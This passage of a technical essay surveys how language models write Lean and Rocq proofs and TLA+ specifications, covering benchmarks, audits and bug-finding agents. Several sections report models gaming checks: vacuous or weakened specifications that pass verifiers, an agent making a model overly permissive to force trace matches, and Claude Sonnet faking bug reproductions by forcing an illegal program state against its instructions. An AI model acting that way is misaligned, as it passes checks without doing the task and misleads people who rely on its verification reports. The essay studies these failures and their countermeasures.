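| TLC passes | parser, evaluation of formulas, search, fingerprints | nothing, except by repeating the search |
| Apalache passes | parser, translation, Z3 | nothing, except by repeating the check |
| TLAPS proof, using Z3 | proof manager, translation, Z3 | the written proof, by running the provers again |
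| TLAPS proof, using Zenon and Isabelle | proof manager, translation, Isabelle | Zenon's proof of each obligation |
| Lean proof | kernel and axioms | the whole proof |

A TLC pass is most like a Lean proof by `native_decide`, because the evidence in both cases is that a program ran and gave the right answer. A fault anywhere in TLC's evaluation of formulas can cause a false pass, whereas Lean's kernel normally rejects an invalid proof produced by a faulty tactic. Users can recheck stored proofs after a fix to Lean's kernel, but they have to repeat the search after a fix to TLC.

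The usual reply is that the need to trust TLC matters little, because most of its value comes from the bugs it finds. Zhou and Tripakis write that industry typically uses model checking to find error traces quickly, as well as to verify finite systems and bounded versions of infinite ones. When TLC found the 34-state behaviour, the CCF team didn't need to trust it, because they turned the behaviour into a test and the C++ program failed. If a fault in TLC had hidden that behaviour, they would have been no worse off than without TLC, unless seeing the check pass had made them less careful.

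This is a good reply for engineers who use TLC while they design a system. It is much weaker when someone presents a TLC pass as evidence that a design is safe, which is why NVIDIA had to test the tool. In that case it makes sense to repeat the run with a current version, a single worker and a new fingerprint function, and to check an inductive invariant with Apalache or TLAPS if anyone can find one. Even then, a rare fault in TLC is probably less of a risk than a model that is too small.

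## Language models that write verified code and Lean proofs

Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so a language model can write proofs by trial and error. The model attempts a proof, Lean returns an error message or an unproved goal, and the model revises the proof. A wrong proof only wastes computing time, because Lean rejects it.

The failed induction about a summing loop, mentioned earlier, is a typical case. In Lean, with s as the starting value, the first attempt looks like this:

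```lean
def sumFrom (s : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []      => s
  | x :: xs => sumFrom (s + x) xs

theorem sumFrom_zero (l : List Nat) : sumFrom 0 l = l.sum := by
  induction l with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => simp [sumFrom, ih]
```

Lean accepts the `nil` case but reports an unsolved goal in the other one. The important part of the message is this, with the goal after the symbol `⊢`:

```
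ih : sumFrom 0 xs = xs.sum
⊢ sumFrom x xs = x + xs.sum
```

A model can tell from this message that `ih` covers only loops that start from 0, and can then prove the stronger theorem:

```lean
theorem sumFrom_eq (s : Nat) (l : List Nat) :
    sumFrom s l = s + l.sum := by
  induction l generalizing s with
  | nil => simp [sumFrom]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [sumFrom, ih, Nat.add_assoc]
```

The words `generalizing s` give an induction hypothesis that covers every starting value. The original claim is the case s = 0.

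People also prove theorems this way, but a language model can make far more attempts, and nobody has to read the failures. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Lean would then identify the valid proofs, which someone would otherwise have to find among dozens of plausible wrong ones.

A model's repeated attempts at the same proof are not independent. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VeriContest* with Verus, which checks Rust programs against specifications written in the code. On 200 proof tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 10.5% with one attempt and on 20.5% with ten separate attempts. Ten attempts would have given 67% if every task had been equally hard, so some tasks must be nearly impossible for a model that starts afresh each time. When GPT-5.5 received its failed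 proof and the error messages from Verus, it reached 48.5% within ten rounds of repair. The much weaker GLM-4.7-Flash gained nothing from further rounds and stayed at 2.5%.

### Using proofs as a training signal

Automatic checking also makes reinforcement learning possible, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely in future. Lean can supply the reward for any theorem without a human grader. A proof is a better signal than a set of tests because it covers every input.

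The difficulty is that a model gets no reward at all on theorems it never proves, so it learns nothing from them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, therefore also reward good plans. Their model splits a theorem G into lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ and writes a proof that the lemmas imply G. The plan's score is

S = v × max(1 − D/d(G), 0), where D = T × log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T))

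d is the number of operators in a statement, such as "and", "for all" and the program's own functions. D is slightly larger than the count for the most complicated lemma, and T controls how much larger. The factor v is 1 if Lean accepts the proof of G from the lemmas and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma, and 0 otherwise.

One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the only element of a list that appears once. Its correctness theorem has 18 operators, and the model splits it into two lemmas, one with 7 operators and one with 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54.

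The random tests are needed because a false lemma implies everything. Without them, a model could reduce any theorem to the short claim that some list is empty and has a length greater than zero. This plan would get a high score but be impossible to complete.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it first on about 432,000 examples produced with help from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then with reinforcement learning, which they report added only a modest improvement. The model proved 62.0% of 427 Lean tasks. The best of nine other models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, reached about 24%. Those models had 128 attempts at each task but mostly wrote whole proofs without feedback, so part of the difference probably comes from the repair loop rather than the training.

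### From 62% to nearly everything

Seven months later, a general-purpose model did better with no special training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, by a team from Amazon Web Services and Case Western Reserve University, describes EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's Fable 5 as a group of agents. An agent can start others to try different strategies or prove a lemma. Each has its own context, so it can make dozens of failed attempts and return the finished lemma without adding the failures to the main agent's context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The team did not test Fable 5 without this setup, so it is unclear how much the setup contributes.

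| Benchmark | Tasks | Goedel-Code-Prover | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (introductory programming exercises) | 189 | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER (short Python-style problems) | 161 | 54.0% | 79.0% of the 143 that work in a recent Lean version |
| AlgoVeri (classical algorithms) | 77 | 62.3% | 100% |

EasyProver's figures include tasks in which it proved that the theorem was false, while Goedel-Code-Prover's include only proofs. A fourth benchmark collects 600 verification conditions from existing verification projects. Earlier systems had proved at most 3% of them, while EasyProver proved 588 and disproved 9.

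Since these benchmarks could no longer measure progress, the team built a harder one from Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, translated into Lean with Aeneas. Rust's fixed-width integers make these programs harder to verify. For example, a binary search might compute the middle of a range as (lo + hi) / 2. This always works for Lean's natural numbers, which cannot overflow, but for unsigned 64-bit integers someone has to prove that lo + hi stays below 2^64, even though the midpoint itself would fit.

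EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements about these programs and proved 1,054, or 52.7%. The rate was 66.7% on easy problems and 37.6% on hard ones. It neither proved nor disproved 943 statements. Some of those may be false, because a language model wrote them and random testing does not catch every mistake.

### Specifications, code and proofs

In all these tests, the model received the program and the specification and had to write only the proof. Xie and colleagues also tested the other tasks, on 1,006 competitive programming problems in Rust. These are three of the ten models' scores, with one attempt per problem and no feedback:

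| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |

Models are much better at code because they were trained on far more of it. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it wrote code from a formal specification instead of an English description. A common mistake was to write code with types that exist only in specifications, such as unbounded integers.

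The proof scores would be higher with feedback, and EasyProver's results suggest that proofs are no longer the main obstacle for small programs. But verifier feedback cannot show the model that its specification is wrong. *VERINA* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes a list and a number k. The model's precondition required k to be less than the number of different elements in the list, but k may also equal that number. Lean accepts this specification, and a proof based on it would be valid but would not cover the excluded case.

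Benchmarks therefore need another way to grade specifications. Xie and colleagues turn a specification's postcondition, the part that describes the result, into a program and run it on correct and incorrect outputs. CLEVER requires a Lean proof that the model's specification is equivalent to one written by a person, which is a stricter check than running examples, provided the person's specification is correct.

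### The audit of CLEVER

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three sets of agents on the whole CLEVER benchmark, one using Kimi K2.5, one GPT-5.4 and one Claude Opus 4.6. They found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings.

Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 contain mistakes in writing Lean. The most common is to use "and" where the author meant "if … then". Suppose a function f should return an element of any non-empty list:

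```lean
def Intended (f : List Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, l ≠ [] → f l ∈ l

def Written (f : List Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, l ≠ [] ∧ f l ∈ l
```

`Written` requires every list, even the empty one, to be non-empty, so no function satisfies it. Fifteen problems have errors of this type, and twelve have errors in which Lean groups the parts of a formula differently than the author expected.

CLEVER's scoring also has a flaw of its own. To show that specifications P and Q are equivalent, a model proves that for every function f,

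(∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)

If no function satisfies P and no function satisfies Q, both sides are false for every f, so the equivalence is true. Two impossible specifications therefore count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. The Claude-based agents proved two such equivalences.

The scoring can also reject good specifications. If a problem asks for the largest element of a list and doesn't mention the empty list, one specification might leave that case open and another might require the answer 0. Both are defensible, but they are not equivalent. For 13 problems with a sound reference, the Claude agents produced only specifications of this kind. Four more problems were impossible for other reasons, including two that require a proof of an open conjecture.

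These flaws made the models look much worse than they were:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Specification judged to be a valid reading (of 161) | 158 | 150 | 140 |
| Verified program by CLEVER's own standard (of 161) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved correct for the model's own valid specification (of 157) | 151 | 142 | 118 |

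When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best systems solved 1 of its 161 problems by the standard in the third row, though with a time limit of ten minutes. The second and fourth rows are weaker evidence than the others because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable.

The audit also found that proof attempts exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For 34 of the others, the Claude agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification, so Lean accepted a theorem that did not establish what the problem required. This was more common when the flaw made the specification too weak. Comparing two specifications found more errors than trying to prove a program correct.

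### When the program changes

Programmers constantly reorganise code without changing what it does, and a proof may depend on how the code was written. A function that returns a number's last digit can show the problem:

```lean
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
```

Suppose someone moves the calculation into a helper function:

```lean
def digitHelper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := digitHelper n
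```

When a proof begins by replacing `lastDigit n` with its definition, it now gets `digitHelper n` instead of `n % 10`. Its next step may then fail, even though the theorem is still true.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 refactorings of VERINA programs, each proved in Lean to preserve the program's results, and tested whether the old proofs worked on the new programs. Across all types of refactoring, 48% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 59% to 65% of those written by three small models trained to write proofs. When the refactoring moved code into a helper, the figures were 4.3% for the human-written proofs and 13% to 27% for the models' proofs.

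This does not show that language models write sturdier proofs than people, because the human proofs were meant only to confirm that the benchmark's tasks were possible, and the direct comparisons cover only 21 to 25 short programs without recursion. The three models also proved only about one task in seven.

Most of the failures were easy to repair. Mandiga and Li added the helper's name to the step that expands definitions in the 139 failed proofs where this repair applied, and it fixed 109 of them. The repair is unnecessary if Lean has proved that the new program always agrees with the old one, because the old theorem then carries over directly. Changes that alter a program's behaviour take more work, because someone may have to change the specification too.

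### Passing the check without doing the task

Rute's concern about rewarding models for every accepted proof also applies to much cruder tricks than redefining the plus sign, such as leaving a gap in the proof, adding an axiom that assumes the result, or replacing the theorem with a weaker one. These tricks are easy to block. EasyProver's agents can't edit the theorem's statement, and `comparator` checks the finished file. Xie and colleagues disable Verus's commands for assuming things without proof and reject any answer that changes the given code or specification.

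These measures work only if the statement comes from a source other than the model that proves it, because a model that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a specification that is easy to prove. In the tests on translated Rust code, a separate agent therefore wrote each statement before EasyProver received it.

A language model can also produce empty results by following its instructions. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for a well-known set of Python exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any postcondition. For the rest, the verifier had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the answer was right. The model was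 following its prompt, where the example had no postcondition either.

Vempaty and colleagues also report a stricter figure of 1.9%, which counts only programs whose postcondition refers to a separate specification file. That requirement is probably too strict, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference. Their own system enforces the reference, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Unless the tests or the tools were wrong, those programs met specifications that did not correctly describe the problem.

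### Proofs about 123 libraries

The largest project so far turned existing test programs into theorems, which avoided writing a new specification for each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used software, and each already had small test programs that pass arbitrary bytes to it.

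According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs are in Rocq, not Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

The theorems are about compiled machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor, so readers don't have to trust the compiler, but they must trust the formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux. The programs run in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Compiling the same library for a different type of processor produces different machine code, which the theorems don't cover. They also don't cover functions that the test programs never call, or wrong answers that cause no crash.

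Trying to prove the theorems exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of these bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found. Where it patched a library before proving the theorem, the guarantee applies to the patched version, and users of the old version still have the bug.

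The usual point of comparison is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers verified by hand. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Claude's proofs took a few weeks and run to about 180 million lines. Anthropic's post has 15 authors. Even if all of them had worked on it full-time for six weeks, that would be only about two person-years, excluding the cost of running Claude and any earlier work on the tools.

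The two projects proved different kinds of claims. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than not crashing. Claude's proofs are also far longer for what they establish. OpenNET reports a typical size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, whereas the seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of C. No one will read all 180 million lines of proof, but this is unnecessary if the proof checker's kernel is sound. Rechecking them takes computing time, and a new compilation of a library may need a new proof.

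### What cheaper proofs leave to do

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make formal verification common and that verification will make AI-written code trustworthy. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He writes that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it. Results from 2026 largely support his view that AI reduces the effort of writing proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people have moved from asking how to prove something about a program to asking what they can prove about it.

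Reviewing a specification instead of the code saves less work than one might hope. In the problems Xie and colleagues collected, the median program has 33 lines and the median specification 26. The specifications are also not easy to review. After experts had checked them, automatic tests with wrong outputs still found 60 that were incomplete. People also make mistakes when they write specifications, including the 80 flawed ones in CLEVER.

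The same limits apply to larger programs. Tolmach and Klaus, who verify software for a living, discuss an example in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, since formalising a program forces people and models to make their assumptions explicit. It does not show that the program is correct, because the model chose what to formalise and which properties to prove. They conclude that the hard part is now the specification and the modelling. Both bugs in lean-zip likewise "sat outside the boundary of what the proofs cover" (jmason.ie, 2026).

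Verification therefore saves the most review when a short statement covers a lot of code. "This program never crashes" is as easy to read for a million instructions as for ten. The claim that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False` is also short, although Claude's proof of it is long. Verification also works well for a fast program when someone can write a slow, obvious version, since the specification is then that both give the same result. A payroll system or a game is much harder to verify, because the requirements are about as long as the code and change every month. A language model can redo the proofs after each change, but someone still has to read the new specification and decide whether it is what the users want.

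## Language models that write TLA+ specifications and proofs

When a language model writes a Lean proof, someone has usually fixed the theorem in advance, and Lean rejects every attempt that doesn't prove it. To write a TLA+ specification, by contrast, the model has to choose what to describe and what to leave out. A specification of the spinlock can leave out the debugging output, but it must keep taking and releasing the lock as separate steps. If the model merged them into one step, no thread would ever be in the "locked" position, and mutual exclusion would hold in the specification even if the real lock was faulty.

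TLC can't tell whether the choice was a good one. It even passes a lock that does nothing:

```tla
Init == /\ flag = FALSE
        /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]
Next == UNCHANGED vars
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`UNCHANGED vars` means that no variable changes. Every thread stays idle forever, so TLC finds a single state, in which no thread is locked, and reports no error. It doesn't report a deadlock because the state is its own successor. Any test of how well language models write specifications has to handle specifications like this one, which pass because nothing happens, and the published scores depend heavily on how the test handles them.

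### Describing existing code

SysMoBench, the benchmark from which the spinlock comes, asks for TLA+ models of eleven real systems. The spinlock has 213 lines of Rust. Etcd, a database that many cloud systems use to store their configuration, has 2,159 lines of Go for its version of the Raft protocol. Cheng and colleagues score each specification in four stages:

1. Syntax: whether the specification parses, with up to half marks if only its separate actions do.
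2. Execution: the share of its actions that TLC can run without an error.
3. Conformance: the share of the program's logged actions that the specification matches in trace validation.
4. Invariants: the share of a fixed list of safety and liveness properties that hold.

The frozen lock fails the third stage, because the log of a real run contains steps that it doesn't allow.

Cheng and colleagues tested four language models in 2025. Each had five tries per system, of which the best counted, and could revise its specification up to three times after a parsing or runtime error. It got no feedback on conformance or invariants. All four wrote spinlock specifications that parsed and ran, but only one got as far as the last two stages with Etcd:

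| Language model | Spinlock: conformance | Spinlock: invariants | Etcd: syntax | Etcd: execution | Etcd: conformance | Etcd: invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 100% | 48% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 86% | 50% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 100% | 50% | – | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4's specification of Etcd satisfied 69% of the properties but matched only 8% of the program's actions. This is possible because a specification that does very little breaks few safety rules. With a method that translates the code statement by statement before organising it into a specification, the same model matched 15% of the actions and satisfied 92% of the properties.

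Across the systems, the specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to weak reasoning about time, including missing or wrong fairness conditions. One would also expect this difference if too little happens in the specifications.

Newer language models still have trouble with the last two stages. The benchmark's developers later tested 11 of them and reported the results on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems research. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the averages were about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Gemini 3.1 did best on invariants, with 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored high on the Asterinas locks but only 25% overall on Redis's version of Raft.

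The developers think that language models tend to reproduce textbook protocols. When they asked Claude for a specification of Etcd's Raft, it produced something very close to the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This tendency led to errors in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of machines. In ZooKeeper's leader election, a server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The specification instead added each vote to a growing set, as many textbook specifications do, so a server that changed its vote was recorded as having two. The specification also ignored messages from a later election round, whereas a real server moves up to that round and then processes the message. It therefore allowed states that ZooKeeper can never reach and excluded states that occur in every election.

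To find such errors, the developers now cut each recorded run into single steps. For each step, TLC checks whether the action in the specification can lead from the recorded state before the step to the recorded state after it. This gives a separate pass rate for each action, except those that never occur in the recordings.

### Writing from a description in English

Designers often want a specification before any code exists. TLA+-Bench, which Bisharat and colleagues released in July 2026, tests whether language models can write one from an English description. Of its 403 specifications, 146 describe systems. The main test uses 100 of these, leaving out 46 that have only one reachable state because any language model would pass them.

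Each language model received a description written by GPT-5 and had one attempt. It could not run TLC or revise its answer. Bisharat and colleagues then ran TLC on the result with the original configuration file:

| Language model | Correct | Parses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 89% |
| qwen2.5-coder-32b | 1% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 7% |
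| llama3.3-70b | 0% | 23% |

Many of the failures were mismatches with the configuration file and had little to do with understanding the system. The file refers to constants and formulas by name, and the language models had to guess some of these names. In one case, the file called the main formula of a clock specification `HC`, but the language model named it `Spec` and also added a constant that the file did not define. Among the three strongest language models, such mismatches made up 64% of the failures, and parsing errors made up 23%. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%.

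"Correct" has a narrow meaning here. TLC checks the properties that the configuration file names, but the language model's own specification defines them. If the file asks for `MutualExclusion` and the specification defines it as `TRUE`, the specification passes. Bisharat and colleagues therefore also applied stricter standards to the 300 answers of the three strongest language models:

| What counts as correct | Answers | Rate |
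|---|---|---|
| TLC passes, and the language model was told the names | 56 | 18.7% |
| TLC passes, and the language model had to guess the names | 30 | 10.0% |
| TLC also finds more than one state, and the property is more than a tautology or a type condition | 12 | 4.0% |
| The property also survives a mutation test | 5 | 1.7% |

The first row covers a separate set of 300 answers. The other rows all cover one set, and the last two apply their conditions separately to the 30 answers in the second row. Of those 30, 18 fail the third standard. Nine never leave their initial state, like the frozen lock, and for the other nine TLC checked only a type condition like `TypeOK`. Some of the latter nine may still be good specifications, since the configuration file determined which properties TLC checked.

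The lowest figure, 1.7%, deserves little weight. In this mutation test, the graders replace the invariant with `TRUE`, run TLC again, and count the answer as meaningful only if TLC now reports an error. The correct spinlock would fail this test because, with `MutualExclusion` defined as `TRUE`, TLC searches the same 14 states and again finds no error. An error can appear only if the specification also uses the invariant elsewhere, for example in `Init`. The graders also count 12 of the 30 answers as failures because their configuration files name only temporal properties, which the test doesn't cover.

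Without being told the names, the three strongest language models got 25% of the basic specifications right, but only 2% of the intermediate and advanced ones.

An earlier study from the same group, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), tested many more language models. It used 26 descriptions, 25 language models with downloadable weights, and four prompt styles. With the best style for syntax, 26.6% of attempts parsed. With a style that guided the language model through the parts of a specification, 8.6% of attempts passed TLC, and none passed with the other three styles.

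Those zeros come mostly from failures in the test setup. TLC often could not find the modules a specification imports, or hit conflicts over the directories where it stores states. The zeros don't show that the other prompt styles are useless. In a separate experiment with one of those styles, GPT-5 wrote 26 specifications. All of them parsed, and seven (26.9%) passed TLC. On TLA+-Bench, GPT-5 scored 4%. The two tests used different specifications, and only the earlier one included worked examples in the prompt, so comparing scores across benchmarks makes little sense.

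Many of the syntax errors were notation from other languages. The models ended lines with semicolons, as in C or Java, or wrote the mathematical symbol ∧ where TLA+ requires `/\`. Public collections contain only a few hundred TLA+ modules, compared with millions of programs in common languages, so these errors aren't surprising. Models specialised in programming did worse than general ones, and larger models weren't reliably better. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 passed TLC on 14 of the 26 specifications, while the 70-billion-parameter version passed on none.

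### Training on TLC's verdicts

One remedy is to train a language model specifically for TLA+. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters, first on 1,053 good examples and then with reinforcement learning. To get useful rewards even on problems the model couldn't yet solve, they gave it broken specifications to repair and rewarded any repair that reached a higher level. The levels were parsing, passing TLC, and passing a mutation test.

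This mutation test is better than the one in TLA+-Bench. It makes a small change to the invariant that should make it false, then requires TLC to find a violation. For a counter n that runs from 0 to 2, it might change `n \in 0..2` to `n \in 1..2`, which is false when n starts at 0. The invariant `TRUE` fails the test because there is nothing in it to change.

Some empty specifications still pass the safeguard. One of its changes turns `<=` into `>=`. In the frozen lock, the number of locked threads is always 0, so the altered claim that at least 1 is locked is false, and TLC reports a violation. The frozen lock could therefore reach the top level. A specification with the invariant `n = n` could too, since the test may change it to "n is not equal to n". Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that subtler tricks than `TRUE` remain possible. Requiring more than one reachable state, as TLA+-Bench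 does in its stricter grading, would at least exclude the frozen lock.

On 30 new problems with one attempt each, the original language model solved none, the version trained on examples solved four, and the final version solved nine. All nine solutions also passed the mutation test. Most described small systems with a simple condition on the variables' values, and most followed the same template. The final version solved two of the three problems about mutual exclusion but none of the three about transactions.

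Spencer and colleagues compare their 30% with the 8.6% in the earlier study, but the 8.6% is an average over 25 language models on other problems. In the earlier study, the same gpt-oss-20b model passed 6 of 26 without further training when the prompt guided it through the parts of a specification. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of answer the test expects.

With eight more attempts at each problem, the language model solved 13 of the 30, slightly more than with the single attempt. With three rounds of repair using TLC's error messages, it solved no more than with the single attempt, because it kept making the same mistakes.

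### Proofs for TLAPS

A TLAPS proof is closer to the Lean tasks, since the theorem is fixed and the provers reject a wrong argument. But few TLA+ proofs exist for language models to learn from, and when Zhou and Tripakis asked for complete proofs, most of the answers didn't even parse. They therefore had the language model propose only intermediate claims, in a simple format that a program converts into TLA+. Their method works like this:

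1. Ask the provers to prove the goal directly, with definitions that a program selects.
2. If that fails, ask the language model for simpler claims that together imply the goal.
3. Have TLAPS check that they do imply it. If the check fails, return the error message to the language model, which has up to four attempts.
4. Apply the whole procedure to each of the new claims.

One example is the theorem that if x and y are integers with 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80, then x = 26. The provers needed a hint, and the language model supplied two claims. The first is that (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81 under these conditions, and the second is that x = 26 follows from that equation. The provers could prove each claim separately.

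A false claim can pass step 3, but the provers then can't prove it in step 4. The method doesn't go back and try a different set of claims, so one false claim makes the whole proof attempt fail.

Zhou and Tripakis tested it on 119 theorems. Of these, 93 come from mathematics, and 26 state that a given invariant of a distributed protocol is inductive. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did best of the six language models they tried, which also included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

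| Method | Protocols (of 26) | Mathematics (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Provers alone, with definitions selected by a program | 10 | 46 |
| DeepSeek writes complete proofs, with up to four attempts | 0 | 27 |
| DeepSeek proposes intermediate claims | 13 | 55 |

The full method proved 57% of the 119 theorems and the provers alone proved 47%, so the language model added 12 theorems. Some of the remaining failures came from the provers. In one case, the language model proposed a claim logically equivalent to the goal, but TLAPS could not confirm within its time limit that the goal followed from it.

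For the protocol theorems, someone had already found the invariant, and finding it is usually the hard part. However, these language models are now old. A language model also wrote the 12-part proof about Raft in *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs*, and that proof is far larger than anything in this benchmark.

### Agents that search for bugs

Engineers who use language models for TLA+ rarely stop after one attempt. An agent can read a whole project, run TLC and the program, and revise its specification for hours. *Specula* (July 2026), the largest published test of this approach, reports on 48 open-source systems. Its default model was Claude Opus 4.8, working through Claude Code.

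Specula's agents first collect properties from the code, its documentation and old bug reports, and must cite evidence for each one, because real systems often differ from the textbook versions of their protocols. In standard Raft, a server treats an entry as committed only after a majority of servers have stored it on disk. MongoDB can be configured to commit an entry once a majority have it in memory, so checking the textbook property would produce false alarms. The agents found this design decision in the project's history and wrote a weaker property.

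They then write a TLA+ model and correct it until it matches recorded runs. An agent can force a match by making the model too permissive. In a specification of Kudu, another database, one agent did this by letting every incoming message overwrite the end of a server's log. TLC then found that a delayed message could delete committed entries, which the real code prevents. Specula therefore checks models against both recorded runs and invariants. A model that does too little, like the frozen lock, fails to match the runs, and one that allows too much tends to violate an invariant.

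When TLC finds a violation in the finished model, Specula's agents try to reproduce it in the real program. About half of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs, and nearly all the others came from mistakes in the model or the invariants. Without this step, users would have to investigate many false alarms.

Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. TLC found 200 of the 249, and the agents found the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. Specula's developers had reported 89 bugs when they wrote the paper, and the maintainers of the affected systems had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Specula took 3.7 hours and cost $57 on a typical system.

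One of the bugs was in libgomp, a library that programs compiled with GCC use to run work in parallel. Threads wait for each other at a barrier and can sleep until there is more work. In one rare order of events, the library woke a thread without recording that work remained, so the thread went back to sleep and the program hung. The bug had been there since 2021. The run that found it took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review, and it also found a bug in a proposed change to the library.

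The number of bugs found depended on both the procedure and the language model. On five of the systems, Claude Opus 4.8 found 2 bugs as an ordinary programming agent, 3 with the standard TLA+ tools (including TLC), and 62 with Specula. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62, and with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none. Sonnet also "reproduced" six false bugs by putting the running program into an illegal state, although its instructions forbade this.

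Specula's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and several of them also built SysMoBench, but the 68 confirmations came from other projects. The developers also report that Specula gets full marks for conformance and invariants on SysMoBench's current tasks. The low scores for single attempts therefore understate what agents could already do by mid-2026. Specula still has a clear gap in liveness, because fewer than 1% of its properties cover it and it mostly relies on TLC's deadlock check instead.

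Smaller projects work in a similar way. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that received recorded runs of a small Etcd program and no properties to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a specification and an invariant, and the model checker found a violation that matched an open bug report. Someone filed the report in April 2026, after the language model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised it. The Sensing & Reasoning Lab at Rutgers University uses TLC to check protocols that AI agents write to coordinate their work. If TLC finds a deadlock or a lock that nobody releases, the agents repair the protocol and try again.

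Repairs need more supervision than searches. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, reports that an agent was good at translating precise descriptions of properties into TLA+ but worse at fixing the specification after TLC found an error. Some of its fixes were physically impossible, and when the cause was a race between processes, it often suggested declaring the race acceptable. Similarly, TLC would pass the spinlock with the split test-and-set if the agent changed `MutualExclusion` to allow two threads to hold the lock at once.
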